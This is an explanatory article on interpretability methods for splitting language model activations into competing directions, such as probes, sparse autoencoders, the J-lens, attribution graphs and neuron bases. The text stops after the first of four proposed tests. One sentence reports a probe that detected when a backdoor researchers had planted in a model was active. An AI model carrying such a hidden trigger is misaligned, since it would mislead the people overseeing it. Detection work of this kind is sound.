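# Decomposing language model activations to find competing directions, uncertainty and commitment

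## What are competing directions in an activation?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece from tens of thousands of candidates. Its activations are long lists of numbers that carry what it has computed about the text so far. An activation is a vector, so one can write it as a sum of simpler vectors, or components. Two components of the same activation compete when they raise the probabilities of rival outputs. For example, when a model is asked for the capital of Australia, one component might raise the probability of "Canberra" and another that of "Sydney". If the model then answers "Canberra", the answer doesn't show that the "Sydney" component was present.

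The search for such components belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computation produces its behaviour. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a basic reason to look inside models: two models with identical outputs may compute them in radically different ways. A single model may also compute similar-looking answers to two different questions in different ways.

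### From text to probabilities

A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each token's position it keeps one vector, called the residual stream, which is usually a few thousand numbers long. The model's layers update this vector in order. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, describes the residual stream as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to.

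Writing here means adding. A layer has two parts. Its attention heads bring in information from other positions, and its multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at a single position. If a(k) and m(k) are the vectors that these two parts of layer k add, and h(0) is the starting vector for the token, then after layer n the residual stream is

h(n) = h(0) + a(1) + m(1) + … + a(n) + m(n)

The formula omits layer normalisation, a rescaling step that Barez and colleagues treat as approximately linear for any fixed input. Because the stream is a running sum, a single vector can contain contributions that favour two different answers.

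After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a fixed table of numbers, the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Each row produces one score, the token's logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If all but two tokens have negligible probability and one of the two has a logit 2 higher than the other, their probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12. The model picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

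### A worked example in two dimensions

A direction is a vector of length 1 that researchers take to represent a concept or a tendency. An activation's projection on a direction is the dot product of the two vectors, calculated by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results.

Suppose an activation is h = (5, 4), the direction C = (0.6, 0.8) favours "Canberra", and the direction S = (1, 0) favours "Sydney". Then h = 5C + 2S, since (3, 4) + (2, 0) = (5, 4). The two components have strengths 5 and 2.

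The projections of h differ from the strengths. Its projection on C is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.2, and its projection on S is 5. Projections match strengths only when the directions are orthogonal (at right angles). C and S have a dot product of 0.6, so an activation containing only five units of C, (3, 4), would still have a projection of 3 on S. A careless reader could mistake this for a "Sydney" component.

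A logit is the dot product of the final vector and a token's row in the unembedding matrix. Suppose for simplicity that the rows for the two cities are C and S. The logits are then 6.2 for "Canberra" and 5 for "Sydney", which gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.77. With the C component alone, "Canberra" would get 0.88. With the S component alone, "Sydney" would be more likely, at 0.69. The components conflict in the sense that each pushes towards a different answer. In a real model, this arithmetic works only at the end of the network. A component in a middle layer still has to pass through every later layer, so researchers have to measure its effect by experiment.

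### Two hypotheses behind the picture

Splitting activations into directions relies on unproven assumptions. The linear representation hypothesis is that a concept corresponds to a fixed direction. Under this hypothesis, the projection on that direction roughly measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction changes the model's behaviour to match. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, in which every concept a network uses has a direction, from a weak version, in which some do.

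The strong version has clear counterexamples. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, two open models, arrange the days of the week in a circle, which does not fit on one line. The weak version has considerable support for concepts such as sentiment and truthfulness, but success with one concept in one model does not show that it holds for others. Results also depend heavily on how the researcher defines the concept. In a small network trained on the board game Othello, linear classifiers were only 62–75% accurate at telling black stones from white ones, but 99% accurate at telling "my" stones from "your" stones. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is well defined only for a stated model, layer, concept and dataset. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) goes further and describes each activation by the region of space it falls in plus an offset within that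 region. In most of the paper's comparisons, this method steered models better than the features of sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions.

The superposition hypothesis is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. A space can hold only as many mutually orthogonal directions as it has dimensions, so some feature directions must overlap (*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, 2026). This overlap causes interference like that in the worked example. If few features are active at once, the interference stays rare and small, and a nonlinear step can suppress it. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) tested this by training tiny networks to compress a long vector into a shorter one and recover it. A slight nonlinearity was enough to make this possible. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language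 models. The usual evidence is that single neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, but Barez and colleagues point out that this can happen without superposition.

If the hypothesis is right, conflict is harder to identify, because with more directions than dimensions, the same activation has many exact decompositions. For example, if we add a third direction along (5, 4) to C and S, we can write h as a single component of strength 6.4, with no competing component.

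### Reading and changing activations

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations. One of the simplest ways to find a direction for a probe is to subtract the average activation on one set of examples from the average on another, which is called the difference in means. A common score for probes is AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Barez and colleagues describe a difference-in-means probe that reached an AUROC above 0.99 at detecting when a backdoor that researchers had planted in a model was active. A score that high shows that the activations contain the information, but later layers may still ignore it.

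Researchers test whether a direction matters by intervening on it. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation. In the example, adding three units of S turns (5, 4) into (8, 4) and makes the two cities equally likely. Ablation removes a component, often by subtracting the activation's whole projection on a direction. Ablating S this way turns (5, 4) into (0, 4) and raises the probability of "Canberra" to 0.96, whereas removing only the true S component would have raised it to 0.88. Subtracting the whole projection also removed part of C, which made S look more important than it was.

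Real interventions have the same weakness, since removing one concept can damage others. A null result is also ambiguous, because the model may contain a second copy of the information elsewhere. Successful steering is evidence of causal influence, but Barez and colleagues warn that the added vector may act through pathways the researcher did not intend.

Entropy measures how spread out the model's output distribution is. The formula is H = −Σ p log p, summed over every token in the vocabulary. With the natural log, entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability and 0.69 nats when two tokens share it equally. Semantic entropy is a variant computed by sampling several answers, grouping those with the same meaning and measuring the spread across the groups, so "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" count as one answer.

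### Four states that can look alike

Four situations inside a model are easy to confuse from the outside. The second column of the table describes each in terms of the decomposition picture, which may not fit real activations.

| State | What the activation would contain | What a user might read |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Two strong components that favour rival answers | "Canberra" on one try, "Sydney" on another |
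| Ignorance | No strong component for any answer | Some Australian city, more or less at random |
| Hedged wording | A component for cautious phrasing, whatever the state of the answer | "I think it may be Canberra" |
| Settled commitment to a wrong answer | A strong component for the wrong answer and no serious rival | "Sydney", every time |

The distinction between conflict and ignorance predates language models. *InfoGatherer* (2026), which uses a mathematical theory of evidence to decide what to ask next, treats them as separate quantities and warns against silently converting one into the other. *Visualizing Uncertainty* (2026), which studies image classifiers, calls contradictory evidence "dissonance" and missing evidence "vacuity". One of its images scored 0.70 for dissonance between cat and dog but only 0.28 for vacuity.

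Output probabilities can be the same whether two competing components are both strong or both absent. Consider a yes-or-no question on which two orthogonal components each have strength 5, and another on which both have strength 0. If the unembedding rows match the directions, both cases give probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 and an entropy of 0.69 nats. *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of logits of 20 and 18, which produce the same probabilities as 30 and 28. The paper also reports that LLaMA-2, when asked to name a president, gave its top candidate a probability of only 0.377, because many names were acceptable answers.

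Their remedy is to use the raw logits and treat logit size as a measure of how much evidence the model has, which would distinguish not knowing the answer from knowing more than one. This interpretation needs some caution because adding the same constant to every logit does not change the standard training loss, so the link between logit size and knowledge depends on a further argument about how training limits that size. Knowing several presidents who would be acceptable answers also differs from being undecided between two capitals when only one can be right.

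Hedged wording is only loosely related to the other forms of uncertainty. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, used a second model to score how doubtful each answer sounded. They compared the scores with semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers to the same question vary in meaning. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation was 0.59, 0.38 and 0.05 on three sets of factual questions. The lowest figure probably exaggerates the mismatch, because the model declined 43% of the questions in that set. When a model declines a question every time, its answers all have the same meaning, so semantic entropy is low however doubtful they sound. But even with a correlation of 0.59, the model could still word many guesses confidently.

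Low entropy doesn't prove that an answer is correct or that it had no rivals. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) took questions that a model consistently got right when asked directly, then looked for natural rewordings of the prompt that made it fail. Across versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma, the model was highly certain in between 9% and 43% of these failures, depending on the model, the question set and the measure of certainty. Steering corrected up to 22% of errors on questions the model had known, and under 8% of errors on other questions, so the right answer was often still recoverable. The output alone cannot show whether a high-certainty error is a settled commitment or a conflict that one side won by a wide margin.

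Models also don't reliably mention a conflict. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and mid-sized models two opposing roles at once, such as buyer and seller, with equal authority. When asked whether the roles were compatible, the models raised the conflict in 96% of responses. In ordinary tasks under the same instructions, half the answers did not mention it. Even among answers that looked like compromises, 35% favored one side. These conflicts were between instructions, and another language model did the labelling, so the figures may not transfer to conflicts over facts. They do show that an answer that doesn't mention a conflict is only weak evidence that there is none inside the model.

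Some evidence suggests that internal signals do better. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, sorted wrong answers by whether the model voiced doubt and whether any rephrasing of the question produced the right answer. They then re-evaluated 14 published methods on two models. The detection methods flagged wrong answers more readily when the model voiced doubt than when it was confident. For confident errors that no rephrasing corrected, signals from inside the model were more informative than signals from its output.

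That result is about detecting errors, which is easier than telling the four states apart. If splitting an activation into components can separate the states, conflict should appear as two strong components that move the answer in opposite directions when researchers change them, and ignorance as the lack of any such component. Changing a hedging component should alter the phrasing but not the answer. A settled error should have no strong competing component. But the activation (5, 4) was a conflict under one set of directions and a single component under another, so finding two competing components in a decomposition does not by itself prove that the model contains them.

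## How is an activation split into components?

Most ways of splitting an activation h lead to the same kind of sum:

h = c1·d1 + c2·d2 + … + ck·dk + e

The d's are directions, the c's are their strengths, and e is the error, which is the part of the activation that the chosen directions leave out. Methods differ mainly in how they pick the directions and which strengths they allow. These choices affect whether two rival answers appear as two components, as one component or as part of the error. For example, if the direction C = (0.6, 0.8) favours "Canberra" and S = (1, 0) favours "Sydney", several of these methods give different results for the activation h = 5C + 2S = (5, 4).

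### Directions chosen with labels

The simplest methods need examples that someone has already sorted into groups. For two groups of prompts, A and B, the difference in means is

d = μ(A) − μ(B)

where μ(A) is the average activation over group A. With enough examples, anything unrelated to the grouping averages out. Anything that correlates with the grouping stays in. If the prompts in group A happen to be longer, d will point partly along whatever direction represents length. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the Hugging Face website, gives this as the main weakness of contrastive directions.

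A linear probe is a weight vector w and a number b, which training adjusts so that the formula

p(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

gives high probabilities to examples from A and low ones to examples from B. The direction w often differs from the difference in means, because training also rewards weights that cancel noise. Suppose every activation has the form (s + n, n), where s is +1 in group A and −1 in group B, and n is random noise. The difference in means is (2, 0). The best probe direction is (1, −1), since subtracting the second entry from the first leaves exactly s. The label has no effect at all on the second entry, yet steering along the probe's direction would change it. A probe can therefore be excellent for reading a property and poor for steering it.

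Partial least squares (PLS) finds several directions, one after another. The first is the unit vector w whose projection w·h has the largest covariance with the label. The researcher then subtracts the part of the activations that this projection explains and repeats the procedure on the rest. With one yes-or-no label, the first PLS direction is the difference in means scaled to length 1. PLS is more useful when the label is graded, such as a confidence score from 0 to 100, because a difference in means would need an arbitrary cut-off between high and low. It also works well when there are fewer examples than dimensions, although its later directions can easily fit noise in a small dataset.

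For rival answers, the choice of groups to contrast matters more than the choice among these three methods. Suppose a researcher contrasts activations that precede "Canberra" with activations that precede "Sydney" and obtains a direction along C − S. The projection onto this direction is zero both for 5C + 5S and for an activation that contains neither component. A single contrast between two answers measures only the balance between them, so it cannot distinguish conflict from ignorance. Contrasting each answer with a neutral baseline gives two directions and two scores, and a conflict should then produce two high scores. Both approaches require the researcher to know the candidate answers in advance, so they would miss "Melbourne" if it were the model's real second choice.

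Two directions found against a neutral baseline will usually overlap, since both answers are Australian cities. To remove the overlap, researchers split one vector into a part that lies along the other and an orthogonal rest. For any vector v and unit direction u,

v = (v·u)u + [v − (v·u)u]

For C and S, the shared part is 0.6S = (0.6, 0) and the rest is (0, 0.8). The shared part accounts for 36% of C's squared length. If the unembedding rows for the two cities are again C and S, adding one unit of C raises the "Canberra" logit by 1 and the "Sydney" logit by 0.6, so the gap between them widens by 0.4. Adding one unit in the direction of the rest, which is orthogonal to S, raises "Canberra" by 0.8 and doesn't change "Sydney", so the gap widens by 0.8.

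The split is asymmetric because it leaves S whole and removes the shared content from C. A researcher who started from C would do the reverse. The split is also purely geometric, so the model may not use the shared part as a unit. Only an intervention on that part can test whether it does.

### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) needs no labels. The principal components are the eigenvectors of the activations' covariance matrix. This matrix is the average of (h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ over the activations h in a dataset, where μ is their mean. The first component is the direction along which the activations vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the earlier ones. Any activation in the dataset is μ plus a weighted sum of the components, and the first few often give a good approximation.

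The right-angle rule works badly for rival answers. If every activation in a dataset is aC + bS, and the strengths a and b vary independently and by the same amount, PCA returns C + S and C − S, scaled to length 1, with 80% and 20% of the variance. It does not return C and S themselves, because they overlap.

Moving along C + S raises both logits equally, so the component with four-fifths of the variance does not affect which city has the higher logit. That depends entirely on the component with the remaining fifth. The larger component is still useful here, because a high value on it means that both candidates are strong. But a researcher could not tell from the variance figures alone what each component does, and the first principal component of a real dataset may reflect something uninteresting, such as a token's position in the text.

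Variance also depends on the dataset. A component with the same strength in every example has zero variance and becomes part of the mean μ, even if removing it would change every answer. PCA is most helpful for finding a small set of candidate directions, which researchers can then test by steering or ablation.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its directions from a large collection of unlabelled activations, usually taken from one layer. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, write its two steps as

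z = σ(h·W_enc + b_enc)

ĥ = z·W_dec + b_dec

The first step is the encoder. It turns the activation h into a long list of feature strengths, z. The function σ sets most of them to zero; a common choice is ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero and keeps the rest. The second step, the decoder, multiplies each strength by a fixed direction, which is one row of W_dec, and adds the results together to give ĥ, a reconstruction of h. A typical training loss is

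loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ(z1 + z2 + …)

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises the total strength of the active features. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a larger reconstruction error. Developers usually fix the length of the decoder directions, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only a set number of the strongest features.

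Because the encoder's strengths are nonnegative, each feature can push in only one direction. A tendency and its opposite therefore need two features, and such antipodal pairs complicate any search for conflict. The sparsity penalty affects the search more directly, because it can favour a decomposition without a conflict. If the dictionary contains C, S and a third direction along (5, 4), h can be reconstructed exactly from C and S with a total strength of 7, or from the third direction alone with a strength of 6.4, so the penalty favours the single component. Whether training creates such a combined direction depends partly on how often the two tendencies appear together in the data.

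Researchers usually label a feature by collecting the texts that activate it most and asking a language model what they have in common. Liu and Deng point out that this describes when the encoder activates the feature, but not what the decoder then adds to the residual stream. They multiplied each feature's decoder row by the model's unembedding matrix to score how much the feature directly promotes each token in the vocabulary.

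This is a natural test for rivals, since a "Canberra" feature and a "Sydney" feature should promote different tokens. However, on average across layers, only 24% of features in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B promoted a recognisable group of tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share was near zero in the early layers and over 50% in the last one. These percentages depend partly on Liu and Deng's choice to set each of their three cut-offs at the median of one chosen layer. The change with depth is more informative, and suggests that a direct token score will miss many features in early layers whose effects pass through later parts of the model.

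Features that promoted a clear group of tokens did affect the model's output. Liu and Deng tested 100 of these features per layer in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B by setting each one's strength to zero, which subtracts that strength times the feature's decoder row from the activation. They compared the change in the logit of the feature's top token with the change after removing an equally large feature that promoted no clear group. The clear feature had the bigger effect in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer. Its median effect ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 logits, against 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison features. They ran each test on the prompt that activated the feature most strongly, which probably makes the typical effect look larger than it is.

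Finding active "Canberra" and "Sydney" features would thus give a researcher two specific things to ablate. The researcher could conclude much less from failing to find one of them, because the missing direction may be in the error h − ĥ or in a feature that nobody can label. Shafran and colleagues found that on average 75% of active SAE features were not directly interpretable from the text at hand.

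### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

The model's own vocabulary can also supply the directions. The logit lens takes an activation from a middle layer and applies the final unembedding to it, as if the remaining layers added nothing:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(h))

Here W_U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the model's final normalisation. This often works in late layers. In earlier layers the output can be gibberish, because the information isn't yet in the coordinates that the unembedding matrix uses. A variant called the tuned lens adds a correction for each layer, trained to make the result match the model's final output.

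In July 2026 Wes Gurnee, Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a third version, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Each entry gives the rate at which one number in the final vector changes when one number in an earlier vector changes slightly. For each layer ℓ, the researchers computed an average Jacobian,

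J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

over a thousand passages of ordinary text, all positions t in each passage and all positions t′ from t onwards. The lens is then

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J(ℓ)·h))

If J(ℓ) is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this is the logit lens. Each row of W_U·J(ℓ) is a direction for one token in the vocabulary. Adding that direction to an activation makes the model, on average, more likely to produce the token now or later. Averaging over prompts matters because the Jacobian for a single prompt mixes the general tendency to produce a word with the word's particular use in that prompt.

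In a small example, *J-Space* applies both lenses to Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers, at the next token after the text "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26. With the J-lens, "spiders" was the top word from layer 22 to layer 24, before "legs" and "claws" replaced it.

The tuned lens performed worst of the three when Gurnee and colleagues looked for known intermediate steps like this one. It tended to show the model's eventual output instead. This is a drawback when searching for conflict, because training a lens to predict the final output does little to make it preserve competing answers.

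#### The J-space

There are more tokens in the vocabulary than dimensions in the residual stream, so any activation has many exact decompositions into J-lens directions. Gurnee and colleagues narrowed the choice by allowing only combinations of at most k directions with nonnegative strengths, where k is usually no more than 25. The J-space is the set of all such combinations. The J-space component of an activation is the point in that set nearest to the activation, which they approximate with an algorithm called gradient pursuit. The remainder is the activation minus this component.

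The number of directions, k, was chosen by adding directions until the next one improved the reconstruction by less than a random direction would. In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the median stopping point was about 25 directions. At that point, the J-space component never accounted for more than 10% of activation variance beyond what random directions explained.

To test what this small component does, the researchers asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then to name it. At every token position, they exchanged the model's chosen item for another. If V is the matrix whose two columns are the J-lens directions for the two items, the exchange works like this:

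1. Compute the coordinates c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V.
2. Swap the two numbers in c.
3. Write the swapped coordinates back into h, leaving everything outside the two directions unchanged.

With C and S as the two directions, the first step recovers the strengths 5 and 2, where plain projections would give 6.2 and 5. Swapping the strengths turns h into 2C + 5S = (6.2, 1.6), which makes "Sydney" the more likely answer, with probability 0.77. In the real experiment, swapping "Soccer" for "Rugby" made Claude report that it had thought of rugby.

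The researchers then tested whether other representations of the same item would work as well. For each concept, they took the activation after the prompt "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the mean over 100 other concepts, much like a difference in means. They split the resulting vector into a J-space part, made from 16 J-lens directions, and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance. They rescaled every change to the same size and counted a swap as successful if the new item, which had started outside the model's ten most likely answers, entered the top five.

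| What the researchers swapped | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The J-lens directions themselves | 88% |
| The J-space part of the concept vectors | 59% |
| The remainder of the concept vectors | 5% |

When they also held the J-lens coordinates at their original values, so that later layers could not rebuild the concept there, the remainder's success rate fell to zero.

The contrast between 59% and 5% is good evidence that most of a vector can have little effect on a given output, but there are two caveats. The J-lens directions come from average effects on output, which gives them some advantage in a naming task. Also, a part with 6–7% of the variance is only about a quarter as long as the whole vector, so rescaling made it much stronger than it would naturally be. A companion experiment partly addresses the concern about rescaling. When the researchers injected concepts and asked the model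 to report them, the remainder produced few reports even at several times the strength.

The directions have less control over answers that require a further step. *J-Space* describes a test from the same research in which a swap such as "France" for "China" should have changed the answers to questions about capitals, languages and continents. The swap produced the appropriate answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength.

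The J-lens is well suited to studying rival answers because its directions are already labeled with words. "Canberra" and "Sydney" could both appear in one readout without anyone having trained a probe for either. But a readout only lists words, so it doesn't show whether the two cities are competing for the same answer or whether the model is using one of them for something else.

Words can also appear in the J-lens readout just because they are related to the text. After the model had read the first few words of an 80-word list from one category, nearly all the words on the list appeared in the readout, including ones it hadn't reached yet. So "Sydney" might appear just because the text is about Australian cities. Names longer than one token are awkward to represent, and the readout was mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model's layers. A later method, U-Space, builds on the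 J-lens to look for uncertainty.

### Regions instead of directions

All the methods so far use the same directions everywhere in activation space. The region-based method that Shafran and colleagues published in February 2026 does not. It relies on mixtures of factor analyzers, an older statistical technique that gives each region its own centre and its own directions:

h = μ(k) + W(k)·z + noise

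Here μ(k) is the centre of region k, the columns of W(k) are the main directions in which activations vary inside it, and z gives the coordinates along those directions. The researchers trained versions with up to 32,000 regions and ten directions per region on 100 million activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Some regions were narrow, such as one centred on the token "National", while others covered a broad theme such as films. Some concepts, including emotions, spanned several neighbouring regions.

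The ten directions inside a region don't have individual meanings, because rotating them together would fit the data equally well. Only the space they span is well defined. If "Canberra" and "Sydney" lie on two separate axes within a region, that separation is specific to the chosen axes.

The method gives each activation a set of responsibilities, which are the probabilities that it came from each region:

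R(k) = π(k)·p(h given k) / Σ π(j)·p(h given j)

where π(k) is the overall share of activations in region k. An activation between a "Canberra" region and a "Sydney" region might have responsibilities of 0.5 and 0.5. But responsibilities always add up to 1, so an activation that fits both regions well can get the same values as one that fits both badly. Softmax probabilities have the same problem. The unnormalised values of p(h given k) would help to separate the two cases. A further difficulty is that a common conflict might acquire a region of its own, in which case the method would treat it as an ordinary single state.

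Shafran and colleagues tested the decomposition by intervention, with good results. It beat a strong method trained with labels on five of eight benchmark tasks that involve locating the part of an activation that carries a particular variable. To steer towards a region's centre, they replaced h with (1 − α)h + αμ(k), where α is between 0 and 1. This adds the target but also shrinks the original activation, including any rival component. If the answer changes, it is therefore unclear how much of the change came from adding the new component and how much from weakening the old ones.

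### Splitting by source

One decomposition requires no fitting. The residual stream is a running sum, so a researcher can record what each attention head and MLP adds to it. The dot product of each contribution with the difference between the unembedding rows for "Canberra" and "Sydney" gives its direct effect on the gap between their logits. In the worked example, the gap of 6.2 − 5 = 1.2 could come from one attention head adding 3.0 and one MLP subtracting 1.8.

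The arithmetic is exact if the researcher holds the final normalisation at its value on that prompt. The results are harder to interpret, because one head can write a mixture of things and a later layer may routinely cancel part of what an earlier one wrote, whatever the question. Opposite signs therefore justify looking for a conflict but don't establish one. The calculation also leaves out indirect effects. A head that brings "Australia" to the last position may contribute almost nothing directly to either logit, even though every later step may depend on it.

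Attribution graphs try to capture these indirect effects. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from Anthropic. The method replaces the MLPs with transcoders. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but researchers train it to predict an MLP's output from its input instead of rebuilding the same vector. In nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, the strength of a transcoder feature is

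strength = max(0, x·e + c)

where x is the incoming activation, e is the direction the feature reads and c is a constant.

The researcher then runs one prompt and fixes the attention patterns and normalisation at their values on that prompt. With these fixed, each feature has a linear effect on the inputs of later features. Each link in the graph is the earlier feature's strength multiplied by a fixed weight between the two features. The graph also has nodes for the input tokens, the output tokens and the errors left by the transcoders. For example, when Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed a path through features for Texas to the answer "Austin".

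A graph like this comes closest to the definition of conflict, because it can show two sets of features leading to two different outputs, with the size and sign of each effect. Each graph covers a single prompt and describes a replacement model that only approximates the original. Because the attention patterns are held fixed, the graph also doesn't show why a head attended to one word over another, so it would miss any competition that happened there. nuppal's project addresses this gap in the small model GPT-2 by training separate transcoders for the parts of attention that determine which words each head attends to.

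The weights between features can mislead too. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) argue in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that even perfect features would have to interact through a residual stream with too few dimensions to keep them separate. Some weights would then be side effects of this crowding, and would be useless or even harmful. Anthropic had already found in Claude 3.5 Haiku that many weights connected features that were never active together in millions of tokens. A strong negative weight between a "Canberra" feature and a "Sydney" feature is therefore weak evidence of competition unless both features are active on the prompt being studied.

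### Are single neurons already a usable basis?

Splitting by source can go further, down to the thousands of individual neurons in an MLP layer. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes each neuron as adding a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by how active the neuron is. The MLP's output is therefore already a sum of directions with different strengths, so splitting it this way doesn't require training a dictionary.

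Researchers largely gave up on this decomposition because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers usually attributed such neurons to superposition and used sparse autoencoders to address the problem.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence, some of which Cammarata had helped produce. The essay attributes the messiness of InceptionV1's late layers to ordinary design problems and weak tools. In a version retrained with standard architectural improvements, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

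Cammarata reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. The audits count each sign of a neuron's activation separately, as a "pole", because a neuron with a negative activation subtracts its vector. About 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Many apparent mixtures had grown out of a single idea. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" grew to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on which weak activations are included and on what counts as one thing.

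In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026), Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap studied what each neuron adds, whereas most earlier work studied what activates it. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" in two seemingly unrelated contexts, text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and text about the author of the fourth Gospel. Using the J-lens to interpret the vectors that neurons write, they found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

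Other results also support using neurons as components. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of components as SAE features, and that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a verb agreed with its subject. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token through only a few of its many small MLPs. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those MLPs raised the model's loss by 2.9%. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of neurons, which a second model could use to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text.

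The strongest reply so far is that the number of neurons needed per token can grow with model size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep for each token. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold because larger models have many more neurons. Each neuron might be easy to describe, but the full list for one token would still be far too long to read.

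Researchers also disagree about whether the argument is right. Turner and colleagues, writing two months before Cammarata's essay, took it as established that each neuron contributes to several features, depending on the context. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Some of the dispute arises because people are making different claims. A neuron can add one consistent concept and still take part in many unrelated computations, as the "John" neuron does.

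Neurons are useful for comparing rival answers because the model fixes their directions, so a researcher has less freedom to choose a dictionary that creates or hides a conflict. However, the 1% figure is for unrelated concepts, which makes it weaker evidence about rival answers such as "Canberra" and "Sydney". These are closely related, and a neuron that promotes Australian cities would raise both. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually took changes to many neurons. The push towards each city would therefore probably be the sum of many small contributions, and a researcher would have to decide which neurons to count for each city. Neurons also cover only what the MLPs write, so the contributions of attention heads need separate treatment.

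How complete a decomposition needs to be depends on its use. In practical tests, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's team had moved away from trying to decompose whole models and towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months. A study of one suspected conflict needs directions for the two candidates and a way to change each separately, but it can leave most of the activation unexplained.

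### The methods compared

| Method | Main assumption | What it can show about rivals | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, probes, PLS | The labels isolate the property of interest | A separate score for each known candidate, if each has its own neutral baseline | Candidates that nobody labelled |
| PCA | The important directions are orthogonal and vary a lot | A few main patterns of variation to test further | Overlapping rivals, which it mixes together |
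| Sparse autoencoder | A few nonnegative features explain each activation | Two active features that promote different tokens | Rivals merged into one feature or left in the error |
| Logit lens and J-lens | Token directions hold across contexts | Two named answers in the same layer | Long names, early layers, and the relation between the words |
| Mixture of factor analyzers | Activations cluster into regions | A position between two regions | Whether both candidates are strong or both weak |
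| Attention heads and MLPs | Direct effects on the output matter most | Which parts of the model favour each answer | Indirect effects, and mixtures within one part |
| Attribution graph | A replacement model works like the original | Separate paths to two outputs on one prompt | Competition within attention, and errors in the replacement |
| Single neurons | Each neuron makes one consistent contribution | Opposing contributions without a trained dictionary | Pushes spread thinly over many neurons |

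## How can conflict be told apart from an artefact of the decomposition?

Any of these methods can find a conflict that isn't in the model or miss one that is. To check, researchers have to change the supposedly competing directions one at a time and observe the model's output.

### Four tests

A claim that components A and B are in conflict should pass four tests:

1. Both components are present in the same activation, which means one prompt, one layer and one token position. An average over prompts isn't enough, because half the prompts might contain only A and the other half only B.
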